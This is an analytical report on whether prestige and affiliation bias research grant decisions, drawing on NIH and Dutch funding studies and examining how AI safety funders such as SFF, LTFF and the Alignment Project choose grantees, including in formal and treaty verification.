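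Even with those success rates, it would be hard to isolate the reform's effect. A 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 forced NIH to cancel hundreds of review meetings, and as an emergency measure panels discussed only about a third of applications. A new funding strategy, in effect since the start of 2026, asks institutes to consider career stage and a broad distribution of funding (NIH, 2025). NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) adds that institutes should no longer rely on paylines, which are fixed score cut-offs. If smaller universities now win more grants, any of these changes could be the reason.

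### Do review scores add anything to a CV?

If reviewers rewarded only reputation, their scores would add nothing to what a funder could learn about a project from the applicant's record. Li and Agha (2015) tested this in *Big names or big ideas*, using more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants whose investigators had similar publications, earlier grants, institutions, career stages and degrees, those with better review scores still did better. A score one standard deviation better predicts 16% more citations and 8% more publications, according to slides posted by COSSA (2015), an association of social science organisations.

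The panels therefore saw something in the proposals, or knew something about the applicants, that the CV did not show. The result does not rule out prestige bias, because reviewers may have known about reputations that Li and Agha couldn't measure, and a reputation can attract citations by itself. Li (2017) later found that reviewers whose own research is close to an applicant's are both better informed and more favourable.

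*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Among 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. Both results can be true, because with so many grants even a weak relationship produces a clear difference in averages. The relationship is weak partly because the reanalysis covered only the top fifth, where all the applications were strong.

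However, most funding decisions are between applications like these. If scores are such a poor guide to which of two good proposals will do better, a familiar name can easily decide between them, and this is one reason some funders have considered drawing lots among good applications.

Murray, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Bias in Research Grant Evaluation Has Dire Consequences for Small Universities*, analysed 13,526 applications from 2011 to 2014 to Canada's Discovery Grant programme, which supports researchers in the natural sciences and engineering. Among established researchers, the success rate was 20% lower at medium-sized universities than at large ones, and 42% lower at small ones. Among early-career researchers, it was 34% lower at small universities than at large ones.

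Murray and colleagues argue that the gap among early-career applicants can't be explained by the heavier teaching and fewer collaborators that may weaken researchers' records at small universities. New professors built their records as students and postdocs elsewhere, and the academic job market is so crowded that small universities can hire excellent people. Early-career applicants at small universities also got lower scores for training students, even though few new professors have had time to train many.

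Neither argument is decisive. If large universities get first choice of candidates, their new professors will be stronger on average even when small universities hire well. Scores for training may also reflect the opportunities a university offers, and graduate students make up about 9% of enrolment at the small universities compared with 19% at the large ones. In the 2015 competition, early-career applicants at medium-sized universities had a higher success rate than those at large ones (75% against 65%), which does not fit a simple preference for size. The reviewers gave applicants from small universities lower marks for the researcher, the proposal and the training record, which could be a halo effect or a real difference in all three.

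### How one early grant leads to the next

People who have won grants tend to win more of them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to fund science, notes that we should expect some of this if some researchers are better than others. Measuring the Matthew effect, in which winning itself leads to more wins, therefore requires comparing winners and losers who were equally good to begin with.

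In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used regression discontinuity to study a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to researchers who have recently finished their PhDs.

1. Review committees rank the applicants and fund them from the top until the money runs out.
2. The researchers take the applicants just above the funding line and those just below it. These people have almost the same scores, and scores are noisy, so which side of the line they fall on is close to luck.
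3. They check that the two groups looked alike before the decision. In the Dutch data, publications and citations did not jump at the line.
4. They compare what happens to the two groups afterwards. If later success jumps at the funding line but nowhere else in the ranking, the grant is the likely cause.

Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

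| What happened later | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

The early win helped in two ways. Early winners were about 1.5 times as likely as early losers to apply for a mid-career grant, and those who applied were about 1.8 times as likely to succeed (26 of 59, or 44%, compared with 10 of 40, or 25%). Multiplying the two ratios gives roughly the 2.6-fold difference in the table. If winners had applied more often but succeeded at the same rate as losers, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 26%.

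A mid-career grant is worth up to €800,000, so a 16-percentage-point higher chance of winning one is worth up to €128,000 on average. Bol and colleagues also counted three other large grant programmes. Four years after the first decision, the narrow winners had received an average of €40,000 more than the narrow losers, and after eight years about €180,000 more, excluding the original €250,000.

The winners did not pull ahead of the losers in publications or citations after the grant, so better research does not explain why later committees favoured them. The committees may have treated the first grant as a prestige signal, but the grant may also have given its winners time to write a better second proposal. The losers who kept applying may have been the more determined ones, in which case comparing success rates among applicants understates the winners' advantage.

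The Dutch figures may also be unusually high. The programme is the main source of money for young scientists in the Netherlands, so applicants it rejects have fewer alternatives. Other funders' records show a smaller gap near the funding line, and that gap comes mostly from differences in who applies again. The method measures a grant's effect only on people close to the line, not on outstanding applicants whom every committee would have funded.

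Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, isolated the effect of prestige in another way. They took papers that scientists had published before receiving a prestigious appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute "Investigator", and compared these with similar papers by scientists who were not appointed. The appointment could not change the quality of a paper already in print, so any extra citations had to come from the author's new standing.

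The papers gained citations, but the increase was small and short-lived. It was larger when a paper's quality was harder to judge and when the scientist had previously been less well known. The larger increase for papers that were harder to judge fits the model of reputation described earlier, in which names matter more when the evidence is noisy. Fame does distort outcome tests that measure quality by citations, but if this case is typical, the distortion may be fairly modest.

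### What carries over to a small field

AI safety funders would probably find it harder than NIH to hide who wrote a proposal, because many grantmakers in the field know the main research groups personally. NIH reviewers identified more than a fifth of the investigators even though they came from a pool of over 19,000 scientists. The Villum Foundation avoids this problem by using reviewers from other countries, but a funder of alignment research can't easily find qualified reviewers from outside the field. Finding them might be easier for formal verification, where many mathematicians and computer scientists could judge a proof plan without knowing the applicant.

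The Dutch finding that some applicants give up after one rejection may apply less strongly to AI safety, which has several small funders that accept applications all year. Funders could still reduce the problem at little expense by telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to being funded, as Bol and colleagues suggest, so that those who nearly won don't wrongly conclude they have no chance.

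Their results also cast doubt on follow-on funding as evidence that an early grant was well chosen. The narrow winners and narrow losers looked equally good to the committees, but the winners later received more than twice as much money. A regrantor whose grantees later attract large sums may have picked well, or the first grant may itself have made the grantees more attractive to other funders. To tell the difference, a funder would need to track the applicants it nearly funded.

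## Where prestige enters an AI safety funder's decision

Several AI safety funders describe how they make decisions, and one has published its reasons for individual grants. These documents show when an evaluator learns who the applicant is and how that can affect the decision.

### Being found

For most of the money, the funder's first decision is whom to contact. The invited grants from Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and Astralis, described earlier, start this way. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund estimates will give $250 million in 2026, does not take applications for AI safety work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), currently supports only projects it finds itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications, but according to its announcements, it set up an Initiative Committee in 2024 to make some grants without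 them.

Six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's main table accept general applications. These six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the $1.85 billion expected from all thirteen. The 8% understates how much a stranger can apply for, because Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the total, also runs some open calls. Without Coefficient Giving, the share is 17%. Both percentages are rough, since the amounts are estimates and the table may count some money twice.

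The signal at this stage is whether the funder's staff, or people they ask for names, already know of the researcher. In the earlier model, a funder that never contacts a researcher has no reading of them. It also leaves no record of a rejection, so nobody can compare acceptance rates or see how rejected projects turned out. This would make prestige bias hardest to detect where most of the money is.

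Searching for grantees can also help outsiders if the funder looks in places that send few applications. Astralis does this in Asia, where its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Coefficient Giving also lets people apply through Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations that opened in September 2026 and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated, which probably removes a lot of spam but could also exclude people who used a language model to improve their English.

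### Being eligible

Some programmes formally require an affiliation. The table compares the rules of Mercor, an AI training-data company that has committed $5 million to safety research; AI Forge, a US government programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation; and three other funders. The rules for SFF come from its own guidance and the others from Manifund.

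| Programme | Who can receive the money | Can an independent researcher apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | US universities | No |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Universities, nonprofits and some companies, for applicants in the US or UK | Only through an institution |
| SFF | Registered nonprofits in most countries; companies in the US, UK, Canada and Australia | Only with a fiscal sponsor |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Individuals and early-stage organisations in any country | Yes |
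| BlueDot rapid grants | People and projects in AI safety or biosecurity | Yes |

A fiscal sponsor is an organisation that agrees to receive and manage a grant for someone who has no legal entity. SFF wants this agreement in place before the researcher applies, so the sponsor has to judge the researcher before SFF does.

Nobody applying these rules is judging quality, so they are not prestige bias as defined earlier. SFF attributes some of its limits to US charity law, and AI Forge is meant to support university-led research. But the rules can affect a researcher more than any bias in scoring. If two people have the same plan and ability but only one has a university post, only that one can apply to AI Forge.

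Funders can find it difficult to pay individuals directly. When EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026, the fund's outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction around grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. The successor fund still supports individuals.

### One evaluator goes first

*Our grantmaking process* describes how the AI Risk Mitigation Fund scores applications. The fund assigns each application to one lead evaluator, who writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other fund managers then read both and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which it says is likely to be between 2.5 and 3.

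This order allows herding, in which evaluators copy an earlier judgement instead of adding their own. Suppose a famous employer prompts the lead evaluator to give a proposal a 4 instead of a 3, and two other managers would each give it a 2 if they read it alone. If all three score independently, the employer's fame raises the average from 2.33 to 2.67, which is below a threshold of 2.75. If the other two move halfway towards the lead evaluator's score, the employer's fame raises the average from 2.67 to 3.33, and the fund approves the grant. The same one-point bonus then raises the average by twice as much, although the employer did not directly influence either of the other managers.

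The arrangement also has a benefit, because a lead evaluator who has studied the proposal closely can tell colleagues things they would otherwise have to guess from the applicant's CV. The assessment could spread knowledge or bias, depending on what the lead evaluator wrote, and the fund doesn't publish these assessments.

The fund's criteria also favour applicants with a record of valuable work. The fund is "very open" to people new to AI safety if they have "other signals" of promise, but it does not say what these are. For a newcomer with no relevant work, a degree or a former employer is an obvious candidate, so prestige signals may matter most for applicants the fund knows little about.

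The fund also values what it can learn from a grant. Its managers, then at the LTFF, were the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted that such videos were worthwhile. Taking such chances gives a funder some evidence about outsiders that a more cautious funder would miss.

All of this may describe few current decisions, since the fund now takes no applications and has announced no grants on its website.

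### Chosen evaluators with their own budgets

SFF relies more on individuals. Its *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains that the funders agree on four to twelve "Recommenders" to read the applications. The Recommenders enter how much value they see in each additional dollar for each applicant, and software simulates how the money would be divided. They discuss the results and adjust their numbers, and the funders make the final decision.

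SFF designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable. An applicant with scores of 5, 1 and 1 averages 2.33 and gets nothing under the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's rule, but the S-process could fund them. This helps people with unusual ideas, but also anyone whom one Recommender already knows and admires. SFF brings in new Recommenders every year, which limits how long any one person's network can shape the results, and it tells rejected applicants that different people may see their next application.

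Before a round, an applicant usually has to persuade one of SFF's about 40 Speculators to approve one of the fast grants described earlier (Speculation Grants), which each Speculator can do alone. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* guarantees entry to a round only to applicants who have such a grant. The same condition applies to the new themed rounds on subjects such as animal welfare, which SFF created partly for work that past rounds may have overlooked. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Anyone eligible can apply through a public form, but a Speculator may be more likely to open an application if they recognise the name.

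The rules for Speculators' budgets add an incentive. After the next round, SFF tops up each Speculator's budget according to what the Recommenders thought of their grants:

budget credit = value of the grant × (settlement pot ÷ total value of all Speculation Grants)

The Recommenders measure a grant's value against the best use of money in the round, and the funder chooses the size of the settlement pot. In SFF's example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget grants $50,000 to an institute. The Recommenders judge the grant to be as valuable as $33,000 spent on the best project. The pot is three times the value of all the Speculation Grants, so the Speculator's credit is 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which raises the remaining budget from $150,000 to $249,000. None of this money goes to the Speculator personally.

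The rule rewards Speculators for predicting what the Recommenders will like. Suppose a Speculator expects them to value a grant to a well-known laboratory at $40,000 and an equally good one to an unknown team at $20,000. With the same multiplier, the first adds $120,000 to the Speculator's future budget and the second adds $60,000. SFF tells Speculators that they may back projects the Recommenders are unlikely to value, but that doing so reduces their later influence. SFF also says a poor evaluation can hurt the reputations of both the applicant and the Speculator, which gives a cautious Speculator another reason to choose familiar names.

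The rule can just as easily reward someone who finds a good unknown team, if the Recommenders read the application closely enough to see its quality. But the settlement depends on the Recommenders' opinion in the next round, not on how the project turns out. SFF generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, so its records would not reveal whether the Speculators and the Recommenders both favored well-known names.

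Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, works similarly. Fifteen part-time evaluators advise its funders, and invited "direct grantors" can make immediate grants on their own. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. It also imports applications from several other funders, so applicants don't need connections to learn about it.

These institutions draw on many of the same people. SFF (2025) named nine of the twelve Recommenders for that year's round, and five of those nine were also among the 18 Speculators it names publicly. Five of those 18 now also evaluate for Lightcone Commons, and Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz appear on all three lists. The overlap could be larger, because more than half of the Speculators are anonymous. SFF excludes a Recommender's numbers when it values grants that the same person made as a Speculator, which deals with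 the most obvious conflict. But an applicant who moves from one of these funders to another may still meet some of the same evaluators.

### Checks on reputation

Some checks concern an applicant's conduct or the harm a grant could do, rather than the quality of the work. These checks are not strictly prestige signals, but they also depend on who the applicant is and what people in the field think of them.

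In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's grant process, asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and risks were in dispute. The opinions were positive, negative or neutral, and were not binding, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

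SFC sought opinions from organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, preferring those working in the same area as the proposed grant. They probably know the applicants best, but they may also be the applicants' friends or competitors. Li found the same trade-off among NIH reviewers. SFC normally shares the number of opinions with Speculators and Recommenders but keeps each organisation's answers private. This lets the organisations speak freely, but applicants cannot respond to what they say.

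SFC at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, which it later called a miscommunication. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, also acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused delays and that SFC had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to one alignment researcher, citing public statements that it found contrary to its values. The researcher had already received a Speculation Grant.

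Funders have no shared procedure for cases like these. In November, Young (2026) asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* what grantmakers should learn from the Future Fund, which gave out money from FTX until the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Young, who evaluates for Lightcone Commons, wants AI safety to have a place to report concerns about people, but does not know how to keep it from discouraging others. Manifund's Austin Chen suggested an "AI safety court" to judge allegations. Until something like that exists, a grantmaker who wants to check an applicant's conduct has to ask around. An unknown applicant has no bad reputation, but also nobody to vouch for them.

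### What evaluators give as their reasons

The LTFF used to publish its reasons for many grants. Its *December 2021* report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) covers 34 grants from the second half of that year, worth about $2.1 million. The fund accepted 54% of the applications it did not reject immediately. The report lists 32 of the grants and gives some explanation beyond a one-line description for 22. Fifteen of those 22 concern AI safety or governance, and the others mostly concern biosecurity, forecasting or other long-term causes.

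The table counts what the evaluators mentioned in those 22 explanations. One grant can appear in several rows. The row on earlier grants counts any mention, while the other rows count only points in the applicant's favour.

| What the explanation mentions | AI grants (15) | Other grants (7) |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own earlier work or record | 6 | 3 |
| A reference, another fund's recommendation or an employer's support | 2 | 4 |
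| An earlier grant from this fund or another | 3 | 1 |
| The mentors the grantee would work with | 2 | 0 |
| A university's ranking or a degree from a top university | 1 | 1 |
| None of these | 4 | 2 |

The most common reason was earlier work, which is better evidence than a famous employer, at least when the evaluator has read it. One evaluator wrote of being "consistently impressed" with the research of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher the fund had supported before. Newcomers are at a disadvantage here because evaluators may not have come across their work.

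The evaluators sometimes relied on someone else's judgement. They made a $44,552 grant for AI safety infrastructure largely because a sister fund had recommended it. They gave $45,000 to someone they had "little information" about because that person would be working with Wentworth. For a $70,000 grant for work on biological risk and policy, the evaluator skipped an in-depth review because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would have been happy to pay the applicant if it could.

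The clearest use of institutional prestige was outside AI safety. When a student applied for $250,000 to study biology at the University of California San Diego, the evaluator looked up the university's ranking. The evaluator argued that a better university would improve the student's career and contacts, so the ranking was evidence of the degree's value, not the student's ability. The evaluator also considered a reference from a biosecurity researcher and a conversation with the student.

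Other decisions show that evaluators can put the work first. The fund gave $14,125 to an interpretability researcher identified in the report only by the pseudonym Gurkenglas, because the approach was new and seemed worth trying. The fund may have known the person's real name. It also gave $250,000 so that a professor could hire a software engineer. The evaluator worried that the professor had little experience managing engineers, but liked the research framework enough to accept the risk.

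None of the 22 explanations mentions a personal relationship with the applicant. This is only weak evidence that such relationships did not matter, since the fund showed grantees the text before publication, and evaluators may not notice how a familiar name affects their judgement. The explanations also cover only successful applicants, so we can't tell how many people were rejected because nobody vouched for them.

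The evaluators knew that other funders might read their decisions as signals. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), warned readers not to treat a grant or rejection from the fund as a sign of how an applicant would fare at Open Philanthropy.

### The critics and the funders

Critics argue that grantmakers' backgrounds are too similar to those of the people they fund. Many grantmakers came from research, which critics say makes research proposals easier for them to appreciate than plans for political advocacy. When they seek advice on politics, they may ask people they already know. This fits the earlier point that a high bar works against applicants whose proposals evaluators find hard to read.

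But grantmakers' backgrounds cannot prove the point, because a funder with good reasons to think that research matters most would also hire researchers and fund research. Giving the same proposals to evaluators with different backgrounds would be more informative. SFF's 2026 round is suggestive, because it divided its Recommenders into three tracks and the Freedom Track ended up with $31 million after SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. But the tracks also had different themes, and the round had a second funder for the first time, so the choice of Recommenders may not explain the difference.

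Other critics worry that funders overlook capable people outside a few cities, especially those who work on AI governance in Africa, Asia or Latin America without an institution behind them. They want funders to send scouts to find these people and to judge their work directly, since evaluators otherwise tend to ask whether someone they trust can vouch for them. Funders' published rules partly support this complaint. SFF normally funds companies in only four countries, and the Foresight Institute's recent call strongly preferred people who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub. But the GTR fund has no geographic focus, and BlueDot covers the expenses of people who attend its incubator in San Francisco. The barrier may be lower for a small first grant than for the larger grants that build an organisation.

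The advice to become "legibly excellent" has a further problem. The evaluators new donors trust include Coefficient Giving and Longview, which find most of their grants themselves, so a newcomer who follows the advice may need these evaluators to notice them before donors do. Newcomers can apply to Coefficient Giving's open calls, but only for the kinds of work those calls cover.

Funders reply that a bad grant can cause harm as well as waste money. *Our grantmaking process* gives the examples of speeding up AI progress and "safety-washing", or making dangerous AI look safe. A funder who worries about this has good reason to care about an applicant's judgement, because researchers often have to decide during a project what to publish and what to keep private. But fame is weak evidence of that judgement, and a well-connected researcher may be able to speed up AI progress more than an unknown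 one. SFC consulted its panel about only 30 to 35 of its proposed grants, so a funder can examine the risky ones more closely without treating every unknown applicant as a risk.

Fraud is another reason to prefer people with references. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to avoid applicants who might commit academic fraud, and the LTFF's evaluators worried that funding undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the cause. References help with both problems if the referee has seen the applicant work. An employer's name helps less, because it shows that someone once checked the applicant but not what they found. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund checks legal and similar matters after it approves a grant, and nearly all grants pass. If its evaluators screen applicants for trustworthiness, they probably do so mostly while scoring the proposal, when that judgment is hard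 to separate from their opinion of the work.

Lack of time is probably the strongest reason prestige enters a funder's decision. The LTFF's evaluators said they shortened their write-ups because they had more grants and limited time, and they looked less closely at some small grants and at an applicant whom another institution already wanted. This is a sensible way to save effort. For small grants it can favour unknown people, who get money without much scrutiny, but for larger grants it tends to favour people whom somebody has already checked. Lack of time also affects what applicants learn. SFF gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding, so a rejected newcomer cannot tell whether the plan was weak or whether nobody knew who they were.

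## Which alignment and verification researchers have been funded

Several funders publish who won their grants, so readers can check how much of the money goes to people at well-known institutions. The share varies by funder, with universities leading almost every project in one large programme and receiving about 2% of the money in another.

Funders' public grant lists cover only part of the field. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published the AI grants it was finalising in June 2026, according to Manifund. BlueDot's browsable list includes 851 of its 1,181 rapid grants. The three funders below publish better records, but they may not be typical.

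### Universities, nonprofits and companies

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Its page *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the project titles. Granted AI, a grant-search site, names the lead researchers and their institutions for 25 of the projects. That list is second-hand, but *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* (Adams, 2025) confirms its two entries for the University of Illinois. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the amount, purpose and recipient of every grant.

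The table sorts these grants by the following rules:

- A project counts once, under the institution of the first researcher named.
- A laboratory inside a university counts as a university even if another body handles its money.
- A recipient counts as a company only if its legal name includes "LLC" or "PBC" (public benefit corporation), which misses some companies.
- A grant for research led by a named person, with no organisation of their own, counts under individuals.

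| Recipient | Schmidt Sciences 2025 | SFF 2025 | SFF 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading university | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Other university | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Nonprofit or other organisation | 2 | 79 | 102 |
| Company | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Individual | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 25 of 27 | 88 | 115 |

The "leading" universities are Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Chicago, Cornell, EPFL, ETH Zurich, Illinois, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Princeton, Stanford, the Technical University of Munich, Toronto and Wisconsin–Madison. This list is a matter of judgement. Without Illinois, Johns Hopkins and Wisconsin, Schmidt's count would fall from 18 to 14, still more than half.

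Universities lead 92% of the Schmidt projects that can be matched to an institution, but they received 3% of SFF's grants in 2025 and 7% in 2026, or about 2% of the money in each year. Much of this difference comes from the funders' aims. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), Schmidt Sciences says it wants to make more use of academic expertise in AI. SFF mostly gives general support to organisations, and its 2026 list includes groups that work on longevity, family policy and self-governing cities rather than AI.

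Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Stanford lead nine of the 25 projects on Schmidt's list, three each. Yoshua Bengio, probably the most famous researcher on the list, falls under "other university" because his institute, Mila, is attached to the Université de Montréal. A study that judged prestige only by university rankings would treat his grant as going to an outsider.

In its 2025 round, SFF divided its evaluators into a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, and all three could consider any application that had already won a Speculation Grant. The Fairness Track gave 19% of its $1.8 million to universities, while the Main Track gave them 0.3% of its $15 million and the Freedom Track 0.3% of its $14 million. Because the tracks shared the same applicant pool, the pool alone can't explain the difference. But the Fairness Track was looking for a particular kind of work, and universities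 may do more of it. The 19% also comes from only three grants, to Cornell, Oxford and Toronto.

Very few individuals appear in SFF's lists, and those who do receive their money through a fiscal sponsor, as do many small projects. In 2026, 16 of the 115 grants went to projects hosted by Ashgro, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative or Epistea.

### The Alignment Project and the countries behind the awards

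The UK's Alignment Project has published more about its applicants than most funding programmes. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff cut the 800 or more proposals to a shortlist of 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 from the full applications. Staff therefore rejected at least 87% of the proposals at the first stage, and more than half of the shortlisted ones won a grant. If an applicant's standing affected the result, it could have mattered most at the first stage.

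The announcement describes three of the 60 winners. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a "Scientist AI" that is meant to be safe by design. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on the economics of rules and incentives. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make AI training more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two more Stanford projects, one by Ben Van Roy and one led by John Duchi, so Stanford has at least three of the 60. Funders and universities tend to publicise their best-known winners, so these five are weak evidence about the other 55.

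The 800 applications came from 42 countries, and the 60 grants went to eight, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. This could reflect a strong preference for a few countries, or it could reflect who applied. Suppose every application had the same 7.5% chance. If two countries, perhaps the UK and the US, sent 60% of the applications and the other 40 sent eight each, about 21 countries would be expected to win a grant. If those two countries sent 90% and the others sent two each, the expected number would be about eight, which matches the actual result. Nobody outside the institute can tell which case is closer to the truth without the number of applications from each country.

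Schmidt's list is more American, with researchers in the United States leading 19 of the 25 projects. Researchers in Canada and Switzerland lead two each, and those in Germany and the UK lead one each. SFF does not list recipients' countries, and the address of the organization that receives the money can be misleading. The Oxford China Policy Lab, for example, gets its SFF grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

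### The same people on several lists

Bengio also holds a Canadian award for work on interpretable language models, listed by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. CIFAR and Schmidt Sciences both help fund the Alignment Project, so three of Bengio's awards come from funders that already work together. Counting them as three independent judgements would overstate the evidence for his work.

Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, another Schmidt grantee, are also expert advisers to the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the programme's direction and research focus, and it describes the reviewers and moderation board separately. No published evidence suggests that either man helped choose which projects to fund. But advisers who help set a programme's priorities may make it more likely to value work like their own, even if they see no applications.

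Ganguli was among the recipients of an earlier alignment call by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributed $15.7 million to projects on deep learning systems. Some organisations also recur across funders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, as one of 11 grantees. SFF recommended $315,000 for Apollo in 2026, and the German foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund has also supported it.

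Some of this overlap would be expected whether funders independently recognised the same strong researchers or copied one another. Knowing whether a later funder had seen the earlier award before deciding would help tell these explanations apart.

### Who gets money for formal verification

A formal proof about software shows only that the program meets its specification, the precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. If the specification leaves something out, the proof can be correct and the program still unsafe. Writing good specifications is therefore itself a research problem, and it matters more as AI systems write more code.

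The largest programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. It had a budget of £59 million when the Alignment Project started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. After the Alignment Project grew to £27 million, ARIA's programme was still more than twice as large. A theorist working on proofs might therefore have had a better chance of support in Britain than the Alignment Project's budget alone would suggest.

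The other lists don't show this money going to established academic groups, even though formal methods have been a university subject for decades. The one Schmidt project called "Formal Verification of Software" went to Atlas Computing, one of only two recipients on the list that are not universities. The profile *Evan Miyazono*, on Schmidt's site, says that Atlas will develop an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications.

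SFF's 2026 round has three grants that clearly belong here:

| Recipient | Work | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Computing | General support | $2,776,000 |
| James Payor | Foundations of formal verification | $207,000 |
| Stanford University | Lean verification for safe AI | $75,000 |

Universities received 2.5% of the formal verification money, about the same as their share of the whole SFF round. Three grants are too few to support a broader conclusion, and Atlas Computing's general support may also pay for other kinds of work.

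Payor, an individual, received a grant nearly three times as large as Stanford's, so famous universities do not always get the largest grants. But the evaluators already knew of Payor, because SFF had recommended $202,000 for his research the year before. Organisations outside academia can also have conventional signals of prestige. Miyazono, who leads Atlas's project, has a PhD from Caltech and used to lead research at Protocol Labs, a technology company.

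More funding may be coming. The OpenAI Foundation advertised for a program director for formal methods in September 2026, though it has since taken the advertisement down.

### Who gets money for treaty verification

Treaty verification has far fewer recipients. Under an agreement to limit AI training, inspectors would need to find out what a data centre's chips are doing, perhaps from records kept by the chips. Those records are useful only if nobody has opened or altered the hardware. SFF recommended $598,000 in 2026 for TamperSec, which works on hardware security for AI verification and protecting model weights.

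SFF also recommended $338,000 for Ulyssean, a public benefit corporation that makes "AI verification and security tools". It does not say which kind of verification it means, but the combination with security suggests checking hardware or agreements rather than proving theorems. The two grants make up 1.5% of the round. The $1.2 million for Trustless TEE, a secure-hardware project, might also help inspectors, although the grant's stated purpose does not mention them.

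Both clear recipients are companies, not academic groups. Ulyssean's history also shows how much funding can depend on a few evaluators. In 2025 it received $186,000, all from the Freedom Track, while evaluators in the Main and Fairness Tracks recommended nothing.

SFF is trying another approach with a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories. The inspections would look for security risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory. The prize has no formal application, and SFF offers to check eligibility in advance for anyone who asks. In principle this rewards results instead of reputation, but the laboratories have to let the inspectors in, and they are more likely to do that for people they already know and trust.

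The GTR AI Safety Fund lists international agreements and verification among its priorities. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the fund in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. Manifund's bulletin lists four groups that the fund's parent foundation has supported since 2023: Apollo Research, the KIRA Center, The AI Whistleblower Initiative and Safe AI Germany. The bulletin does not link any of them to verification, so the priority may not yet have led to many grants.

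Coefficient Giving also lists agreement verification among the projects it wants someone to start, which suggests that funders have to look for founders in a field with so few established groups. This could help newcomers, because they have no famous verification laboratory to compete with. But if founders have no track record in the subject, evaluators may rely more on where they worked before.

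### What became of earlier grantees

Nobody seems to have run a proper outcome test on AI safety grants. The closest thing is an old review by the researcher Nuño Sempere, who looked up the people the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2018 and 2019 and judged how well their projects had gone. Because he looked only at successful applicants, his review can show how often funded projects succeeded, but not whether the rejected applicants would have done as well.

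To turn such a review into an outcome test, a researcher would have to sort the grantees by affiliation and identify the borderline ones, which requires the fund's original scores. Even repeating Sempere's review would now give an incomplete picture, because the public database lists 700 of the fund's roughly 823 grants and omits about $4.9 million.

SFF's lists allow a cruder check of whether it funded the same projects again. Of the 88 grants SFF recommended in 2025, 46 went to projects it supported again in 2026. Two uncertain matches, at Cornell and at the longevity group Less Death, would raise that to 48. The returning projects received $33.8 million in 2026, more than half of that year's total, and averaged about $735,000 each. Projects not on the 2025 list averaged about $425,000.

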